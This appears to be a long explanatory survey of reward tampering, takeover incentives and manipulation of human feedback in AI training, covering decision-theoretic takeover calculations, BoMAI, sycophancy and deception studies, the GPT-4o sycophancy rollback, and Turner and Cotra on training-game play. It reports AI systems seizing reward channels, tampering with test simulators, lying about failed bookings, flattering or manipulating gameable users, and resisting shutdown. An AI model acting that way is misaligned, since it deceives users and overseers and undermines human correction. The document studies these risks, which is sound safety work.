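A short calculation shows how much an agent gains by protecting its reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and at each step there is a probability q that it loses the channel for good. Let γ again be the discount factor. The channel is still there after t steps with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the reward at that step is worth γᵗ(1 − q)ᵗ now. Adding up all the steps gives

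value = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

| Risk of loss per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.91 | 90.99 | 500.25 |
| 0.0001 | 9.99 | 99.02 | 909.17 |
| 0.00001 | 10.00 | 99.90 | 990.11 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Cutting the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about 409 to the value for the most far-sighted agent, about 8 for the middle one and about 0.08 for the most short-sighted. All three face the same risk, but the gain from reducing it depends on how the channel's expected life, about 1/q steps, compares with how far ahead the agent looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. An agent that looks ten steps ahead gains almost nothing from protecting a channel that will last a thousand steps on average.

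Each further reduction in risk also gains the agent less. For the far-sighted agent, the next tenfold cut is worth 81 units of reward, and removing the remaining risk is worth only about 10 more. These figures are the most reward the agent would give up for each reduction. But if a stronger fortress takes people's harvest without reducing the agent's reward, any gain is enough reason to build it, which is why Cohen can conclude that the agent would always build more.

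A fight with people would presumably cost the agent something. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses the same formula, with p as the probability per step that people shut the agent down. A takeover costs C once, measured in steps' worth of reward. It also uses up one step, and it then removes the risk of shutdown for good. The agent gains by it when

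C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step, the agent would accept a reward penalty of up to 48.75 to take over. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would accept up to 3.74. If the takeover carries no penalty, the agent gains only when γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), or about 0.91 for a 1 percent risk. An agent with γ = 0.5 and a 50 percent risk wouldn't take over even without a penalty. These results are hard to reconcile with Saklakov's broader proposition that a misaligned agent will almost always seek to remove the risk of shutdown.

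In Saklakov's model a takeover never fails. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, carries no direct penalty, and ends in shutdown if it fails. With γ = 0.99, the agent then needs s to be above about 0.51 when the risk of shutdown is 1 percent per step, and above about 0.92 when that risk is 0.1 percent. So controllers who rarely shut agents down give a patient agent less reason to attempt a takeover. But they may not be able to keep this up. Saklakov treats the situation as a game between the agent and its controllers, and finds no stable peace once the agent stands to gain from a takeover, because controllers who see this have reason to strike first.

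### Buying work with button presses

The reward button is the simplest objective for a controller to own. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes explains how designers might get a hypothetical brain-like AI to want the button pressed. They would wait until the AI understands the world fairly well, turn off or weaken its other drives, and let it watch on video as someone presses the button a few times, each press triggering the reward. They would also have to keep their promises to press the button, so that the AI trusts them.

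The controller could then get the AI to do a great deal by promising to press the button. In Byrnes's example, the controller gives the AI $100,000 and promises a press if the controller can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The press comes a year after the withdrawal, and in the meantime lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other "funny business". The controller alone decides what counts as funny business. He needs no special skill at supervising AI, and the delay gives the police and the public time to discover harms that the accountants missed.

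All this assumes that the AI cannot yet seize the button or manipulate the person who presses it. Byrnes admits that an AI able to make $1 billion on its own could probably do either, and he suggests that a smaller job, such as building a successful app, is a more plausible thing to ask for in exchange. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, any deal with an AI determined to preserve itself would probably last only while neither side could be sure of winning a fight.

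The year's delay also weakens the AI's incentive to work. An AI that discounts by a factor of 0.99 a day values a press in a year's time at less than 3 percent of a press today, so it would hardly work for one. At 0.999 a day, the figure is about 69 percent. The controller can therefore get long projects with careful audits only from a patient AI, but a patient AI also gains the most from securing the button.

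Rewarding an AI for its work also depends on being able to check that work. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a partly reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer less readily when it is out of sight or has found spilled food. Safety research is difficult in both respects, since people may be unable to verify the work and the AI may have other ways to get what it wants. Byrnes considers rewarding an AI with button presses for finding a better alignment method, so that the button has to work only for a while, but he expects this to fail. The AI might produce a plan that is convincing but wrong, or find it easier to escape than to solve the problem. A second copy of the AI could be rewarded for criticising the plan, but both copies would benefit from getting hold of the buttons.

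Byrnes is less sure what the AI would do after it had seized the button. The AI might force people to press it, build a robot to press it or make more buttons, and it would probably want to remove anyone who could interfere. Even if the button were hidden, so that the reward arrived without any visible press, he would expect the AI to get a copy of itself onto the internet and seek power there.

### Rewards that soon run out

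Capping the reward at each step doesn't help, since the number on Cohen's magic box never exceeds 1 and the agent still has an incentive to keep receiving it forever. Capping the total reward at a low level is more promising. Byrnes quotes a scheme from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI values secret strings of numbers that its controller hands out as tokens. The first token gives the AI 99 percent of the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99 percent of what remains, and so on.

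Bostrom supposes that rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries less than a 1 percent risk. If a failed rebellion earns nothing, rebelling is worth at most 0.98 of the maximum, even if success brings every token. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, from the first token alone. Cooperating is therefore worth slightly more, and the same comparison repeats at every later token.

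The scheme works because the AI has almost nothing to gain from the distant future, like an agent with a very low γ. It fails if the AI doubts that the controller will deliver the reward. People change their minds, raise their standards, fall ill or fail to notice good work, and Bostrom observes that these risks together could exceed the risk of seizing the supply. The controller also has to recognise good work to reward it. Byrnes adds that designers today cannot simply give an AI such a final goal, and thinks tokens would be only marginally better than a button on a wall.

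### An agent in a sealed room

A more thorough way to stop an agent from valuing the future is to end its episode before anything outside can affect its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called BoMAI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks questions and gives rewards. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase reward in the current episode, and it can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards have all been given, so power over the outside world can't increase them. BoMAI can still learn from every earlier episode, because caring only about the current episode's reward doesn't limit what it remembers.

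The agent also has to believe that later events outside the room don't affect its reward, but it might learn a mistaken model of the world in which they do. To prevent this, the design favours models that need less computer memory. It assumes that a mistaken model that still predicts accurately needs more memory than the true one, because it has to represent more of the world. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty on memory, the agent will with probability close to 1 eventually stop having ambitions outside the room, while earning at least as much reward as a human mentor.

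That guarantee applies only in the long run, to an algorithm that no real computer could execute. They argue informally that the agent would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside. The room must also be able to contain the agent. Cohen warned on Hear This Idea that an agent rewarded over one hour might spend an hour and a half breaking the clock that ends the hour. A safe episode therefore has to be shorter than the time needed to tamper with the timer, and tampering could take far less time than conquering the world.

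Ending the episode removes the agent's reason to secure the channel for the future, but not its reason to tamper with it now. If tampering always works, even an agent that cares only about the present step prefers to tamper. BoMAI could deceive the operator into rewarding a false answer, since it has a reason to give correct answers only as far as the operator can recognise them. It could also threaten to cause harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues consider such threats weak, because the operator could defeat them by leaving the room and doing nothing. They regard deception as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, provided the agent has no wider ambitions. The drawback of this design is that the agent can do useful work only by giving one person information they can understand, so it could explain how to make a better solar cell but could not build one itself.

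### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

The score from Cohen's magic box is perfect, and the problem lies in how it reaches the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the agent faithfully maximises a score that only approximates what people want. The score is "consequentialist", meaning it depends on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the score in advance, and the agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

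They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One is untrained and moves at random, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen goal, so it rearranges the world to suit that goal and probably ruins it for people. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of these two outcomes. On this account, the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent agent can't do much harm.

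One of their examples is a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and scores well when there are few outages and the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Loosening the limits is specification gaming, and modifying the simulator is reward tampering. Together they raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out either trick after seeing it, but could not rule out every possible trick in advance.

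Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe score has to contain:

bits needed ≥ D/a.

Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and what an agent would achieve by maximising a random goal. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one for each level. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the level for a random goal is 0.001, and a is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and a safe score needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

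That is a lot of human feedback, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures. For a coding agent, they estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones prove unattainable. But D grows only with the logarithm of how badly a random goal turns out, so it reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats separate groups of outcomes as unrelated. Human preferences surely have more pattern than that, and whether the limit is prohibitive depends mainly on how much more.

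Limiting an agent's capability can make even a score with very little information useful. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best plan it could choose while knowing nothing about its environment or people's wishes. Under a mild condition, the agent can then do better than that plan if designers choose the score and the strength of the penalty well. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during training, or stop training early. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it, and a tighter limit makes the agent less useful.

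None of this covers an objective that the designer keeps correcting while the agent works. Marklund and colleagues expect such corrections to help, because the designer could respond to what the agent does and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. But the corrections come from people the agent can observe and talk to, so if it can influence them, it can change its own objective.

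## Manipulating the people who give the feedback

When an agent's reward depends on people's judgement, the agent can raise the reward by changing that judgement, and it needs no access to any code to do so. A chatbot that earns reward for each thumbs-up can earn more by giving better answers, but also by hiding a mistake or talking its user into a false belief. Researchers call this feedback tampering, because the agent interferes with the people or data that its reward comes from. (Attempts to deceive automated graders come up later, with the July 2026 attack.)

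### What an evaluator sees, believes and wants

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a simple model of how a person arrives at feedback. The person sees something of the agent's behaviour, such as a video or a written answer. From this they form a belief about which features the behaviour has, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". They then add up how much they like those features:

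feedback = sum over features of (believed strength of the feature × its value to the evaluator).

The intended reward has the same form, but uses the actual strength of each feature. An agent can therefore get better feedback for the same behaviour in several ways. It can change what the evaluator sees, for example by leaving a failed step out of its report. It can change what the evaluator believes about what they see, for example with a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Or it can change what the evaluator wants, so that they come to like what the agent was going to do anyway. Flattery is a borderline case. If it only suits a taste the evaluator already has, it doesn't change their judgement and is closer to specification gaming than to tampering.

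When the robot hand only seemed to grasp the ball, the evaluator wanted the right thing but falsely believed the hand had done it. Lang and Forré propose that developers model the evaluator's beliefs as well as record the feedback. If developers knew the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could credit the feedback to grasping, and training would reinforce the right behaviour.

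This doesn't always recover what the evaluator wants. Suppose an agent can reach either a diamond, which the evaluator values at +1, or a ghost, which they value at −1. The evaluator sees only that the agent reached something, and considers the two equally likely. Their feedback is then 0, which is also what they would give if they cared about neither. The developers need further observations in which the evaluator can tell a diamond from a ghost. Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback determines the evaluator's values if the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all the observations, cover every combination of features that can occur.

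In practice, nobody has a list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré suggest building a stand-in for this list from the internal representations of a large AI model. The stand-in would only need to be able to express the person's real features. They have not tested this, and a wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs would again cause feedback to be credited to the wrong behaviour.

### How training produces flattery

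An agent can learn to manipulate its evaluators without intending to, or even knowing that they exist, because training reinforces whatever earned a good rating. The most familiar result is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false or unwise.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons between answers. In an idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

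Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20 percent of the time before training and corrects it 80 percent of the time. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting, the model will agree about 40 percent of the time after training with β = 1, and about 65 percent with β = 2. If correcting scores one point more, agreement falls to about 8 percent with β = 1. A model that never agreed with the claim before training won't start to, because training multiplies the existing probability of agreeing, which is zero.

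Scores vary among both agreeing and correcting answers. Sycophancy then increases if the average of e^(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. When β is small, this is nearly the same as comparing average scores. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts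 and fell on the others, which were the majority. These percentages describe how reward models score responses generated for the study, so they don't measure how often a deployed chatbot flatters people.

The evaluators may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Thumbs-up buttons in chat products collect this kind of rating.

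### More convincing but no more correct

A flattering answer matches a belief the user already holds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training also teaches models to give people new false beliefs. Earlier experiments had mostly told models to deceive or rewarded them for known tricks. Wen and colleagues used standard methods and rewards, then hired people to judge the models' outputs.

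In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on people's judgements of this task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

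| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

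The trained models invented statistics that looked authoritative, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and argued for it without contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than guessing on these models.

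In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore that training exploited the gap between what earned reward and what was true. People with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but the models had never encountered these evaluators and had learned only what tends to get past a hurried reader.

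### Targeting the susceptible few

A chatbot has more information about its user than Wen and colleagues' models had about their evaluators, and can adjust its behaviour to the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users because experimenting on real ones would be hard to justify. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

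In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it told them. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users asked about something harmful they were considering, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

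The best-known result comes from a therapy-like setting in which simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

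Training can favour manipulating gameable users even when they are a small minority. For example, 2 percent of users might be gameable, rewarding encouragement with 1 and sound advice with 0, while ordinary users do the opposite. A chatbot that always gives sound advice then averages 0.98, one that always encourages averages 0.02, and one that gives each group what it rewards averages 1. Training favours the third policy as long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart, and feedback from ordinary users doesn't discourage it because they still get sound advice. The change is easy to overlook because average satisfaction rises by only 0.02. Reviewers who read 50 randomly chosen conversations also have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

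Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to reveal the problem, because the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same on them as the original. Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data with another language model. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

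When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. This reasoning could be a plan to manipulate people for their own good, or an excuse for behaviour that training had already instilled. They don't consider written reasoning reliable enough to tell which.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gameable users were invented, and their descriptions often presented them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, but it is still unknown how many real users would reward bad advice. These 2024 experiments also used small models that are now far out of date. Since then, evidence has come from products with real users.

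### Feedback from real users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please its users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

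The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including to the model's memory and how recent its data was, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

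Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's behaviour. The results looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results from users. The company thus relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check the training, so a model that had become better at winning approval would do well on the check.

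OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The objective was bad, but OpenAI kept control of it throughout, so this wasn't goal capture. The episode also doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal alone caused the change in the model's behavior. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish separate tests of each change in the update.

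*CharacterFlywheel (2026)* provides a contrasting case from a production system for chatting with fictional characters. It describes 15 versions of a model that its developers trained to make people engage more, using reward models that they updated between versions. They also tested new versions on real users. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the test on real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent.

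Wen and colleagues' models learned tricks that raised their reward and also worked on people, but version 12's tricks only raised its score from a model of people. This may be because Wen's evaluators had only a few minutes to judge something difficult, whereas users can tell at once that a conversation is dull. The developers decided to keep future win rates below 65 percent, and engagement recovered. But higher engagement does not necessarily mean that users benefit. Version 11 had raised engagement per active user by 18.2 percent, which could mean that people found the conversations better or just harder to leave.

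Developers could respond by ignoring users' ratings and relying on written rules or on other AI models as judges. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for that approach. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that it would discard useful information. Models revised their answers with and without access to a user's feedback, both in artificial cases with known correct answers and in realistic ones. The revisions made with feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges often missed the improvement and preferred the worse revision. An AI judge may therefore be less influenced by flattery than a user is, but still miss a fault that the user has pointed out.

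### Which version of a person's wants should count

The experiments so far had a standard that the agent couldn't affect, such as the correct answer to a question. If an agent can change what people want, there may be no such standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the agent does.

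In their main example, a system can either show a man named Bob content that turns him into a conspiracy theorist or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores each step of being left alone at +10 and each step of being influenced at −100. Once influenced, he scores being left alone at −100 and being influenced at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts five times.

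| Whose scores count | Always leave Bob alone | Always influence Bob | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | 300 | Influence him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 | Influence him |

In the second row, Bob objects to the first step of influence and welcomes the other four. Influencing him is the better plan with at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system trained on clicks most closely resembles this row, because it counts each click as the user makes it. RLHF resembles the bottom row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

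Even the top row, which seems the safest, has problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wants, it will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Following someone's original wants can also change those wants. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

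The original Bob's scores and the influenced Bob's scores have no obvious common scale, so one could object that the answer depends on arbitrary numbers. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score it at −1,000, but the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply.

Carroll and colleagues have a more basic reason to doubt that better numbers would help. They describe an AI trainer that can encourage a tired woman named Diana to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want encouragement, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. They give this example exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat them alike, so judging which changes are legitimate requires some other criterion.

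They compare eight possible rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction. It protects Bob but also stops the trainer from helping Diana.

This also weakens the case for controlling an agent through an editable goal. Once the system has influenced Bob, regularly asking him what he wants and retraining the system on his answers won't fix a bad goal, because he will ask it to carry on. The system then controls its own goal without blocking any edits, because it has influenced the person who makes them. A later section covers designs that try to prevent this with a learning process that the agent cannot bias.

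Shortening the agent's episodes reduces its reason to secure power but has mixed effects on manipulation. A short-sighted system cannot carry out a long campaign of persuasion and wouldn't benefit from one whose benefits came late. But some influence works in a single step. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid it.

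### Persuasion that informs

A model that explains why its surprising answer is correct changes what the evaluator believes and earns more reward by doing so, but this isn't manipulation. Lang and Forré's equation suggests one way to tell honest persuasion from deception: honest persuasion brings the evaluator's beliefs closer to the features that the behaviour really has, while deception moves them further away. A model can deceive even if each of its statements is true. Wen and colleagues' models misled people partly with selectively chosen but genuine quotations.

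Such a line is harder to draw for wants, because there may be no correct set of wants for a person to move towards. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the user may be the whole purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. A ban on influence would rule out these uses, even when every version of the user would be glad of the change.

Researchers also need to distinguish attempts to manipulate from successful ones, because a model can use manipulative techniques often with little effect, or change many minds without using any. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses such techniques and, separately, whether participants change their beliefs or make different decisions with something real at stake. Its experiments involved people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered questions of public policy,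 finance and health.

Williams and colleagues expected a chatbot to learn more severe manipulation in longer conversations, but training over as many as ten steps produced no significant increase over training on one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make sustained manipulation more effective. The result is only weak evidence that users resist such manipulation, since the chatbot may never have learned to attempt it.

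## Whether training produces agents that pursue the score

The arguments about tampering and takeover concern an agent that chooses its actions by the reward they will bring. Training doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. An agent may score highly because it wants the reward, because it wants something that usually comes with the reward, or out of habit. Alex Turner and Ajeya Cotra, two AI safety researchers, set out opposing views on this in 2022, and experiments on language models have since begun to test them.

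### The rubbish collector and the button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A person would qualify if they preferred the brain's reward for eating pizza to the pizza itself. The definition depends only on choices, so an agent could meet it without having any concept of reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce reward optimizers.

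Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before a press, the robot's network recognises a wrapper in the middle of its view, and the robot's arm reaches out. Training strengthens the computations that led to the press, so the robot gets better at noticing and grabbing rubbish. Training doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot had none.

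Later the robot becomes able to work out that the button controls its training and that it could press the button itself. But its habits concern rubbish, and it decides based on those habits. Pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin. The robot also has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and it would then collect less rubbish. If the robot might press the button by accident early in training, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects.

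Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as most people don't aim to pass on their genes even though evolution selected them for doing so. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects.

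Another objection is that some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These proofs generally require the agent to try everything, which real agents don't do, just as a person can go through life without trying cocaine. Turner exempts ideal agents that plan explicitly for reward. He limits his claim mainly to methods that adjust a policy directly, which include common ways of training language models. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

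Turner is less convincing on why an agent wouldn't think about reward from the start. He answers that if the robot worked in a blue room, one could equally ask why it didn't learn to seek blue walls. But unlike blue walls, which come with reward in only one room, thoughts about reward could help in every room. He concedes something close to this when he says that an agent that has to solve mazes and write sonnets might have its thoughts about reward strengthened by both tasks, while each skill is strengthened by only one.

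Turner also says that he had not analysed language models, which learn to predict text before they undergo reinforcement learning. This is a large gap, because such a model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and test scores before it receives any reward. Its reasoning can include "the grader will probably check this" on its first task, and if that thought leads to a higher score, training will strengthen it by the process Turner describes.

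Even if Turner is right about the robot, its objective may not be stable. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, notes in a footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. This would be goal capture even though the AI has no interest in reward.

### Playing the training game

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), considers a much more capable system than the robot. In her scenario, a company trains one general model on many kinds of tasks, using human ratings and other scores, until it can do scientific research on its own. Cotra assumes that this method works, that the company tries to build the most powerful model it can, and that it takes only basic safety measures. She adopts the last two assumptions to see what would follow, without claiming they are true.

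A model that can do machine learning research would understand how people train it, including the psychology of its raters. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Whenever raters hold a false belief, the model can score higher by repeating it than by correcting it. For example, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have scored higher by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra calls the general strategy "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible, and knowingly disregards what people intend wherever that scores higher.

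The company could hire more careful raters, punish lies it discovers, or set up situations that tempt the model to cheat. Cotra expects these measures to improve everyday behaviour a good deal, but she also expects the model to keep playing the training game, adapting to whichever behaviour then scores best. Honesty can match the training game's score only if training contains no situation in which the model could tell that deceit would score higher. Even then, the two strategies would score equally, so selecting for score would not favour honesty. Cotra suspects that training would still be more likely to produce a model that plays the training game, but she doesn't defend that view in the essay.

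A simple calculation shows where she and Turner part. Suppose training favours strategies as it favours answers in Shapira and colleagues' model, with each round multiplying a strategy's probability by e^r, where r is its average reward. If playing the training game earns d more per round than honesty, the odds in its favour after n rounds are

starting odds × e^(dn).

With d = 0.02 and starting odds of one in a million, the two strategies become equally likely after about 690 rounds. With d = 0, the odds stay at one in a million however long training lasts. Cotra's argument holds only if d is above zero, which fallible raters make likely. Turner's robot never has the relevant thoughts, so its starting odds are close to zero, and it would gain nothing from such thoughts while the person rewards exactly the right behaviour. Real training adjusts a network in small steps rather than choosing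 between finished strategies, so the 690 figure shouldn't be taken literally, but the calculation shows how a slight, steady advantage could matter in a long training run.

Cotra leaves open whether the model would end up wanting reward. Like Turner, she draws a comparison with evolution, and she finds it plausible that the model would have a mixture of strange motives. She expects it to try to take over in either case, because an agent that wants reward would gain by securing its supply, and an agent with other aims would also do better without human control. Even a model that wanted to help people would have had to play the training game, so its behaviour in the laboratory couldn't distinguish it from the others. Her expectation of a takeover attempt assumes that the model has aims reaching well beyond its current task, and playing the training game on short tasks doesn't by itself show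 that it does.

### Three kinds of fitness-seeker

"Wanting reward" can mean several things. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a family of agents that want to do well in the process that selects them. Such an agent might want reward for its whole episode, a good return on its next action, or influence over how the model behaves after deployment. All three aims are simple, apply to every task and lead to high scores in training.

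| What the agent wants | Would it seize the reward channel? | How visible would it be? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Yes, if it could do so in time to raise that reward | Probably noticeable at first |
| Return on a single action | If one action were enough, or if separate actions worked together | Looks like the episode-seeker in ordinary use |
| Influence in deployment | Not for the reward itself, but it might seize power to avoid replacement | Hard to notice, because it avoids exposing itself |

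An agent that wants reward on the current episode would exploit a bug that let it overwrite the number used for training, even if its work failed the tests and the official log recorded a low score. Whether it would try to take over the world depends on how long it thinks its episode lasts. An agent that receives its reward after building one piece of software probably has no time to overpower anyone before the episode ends. If it treats its whole deployment as a single episode, a takeover becomes a more plausible way to earn reward.

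Developers could look for an agent that pursues the score with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, but it might reasonably suspect that someone will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

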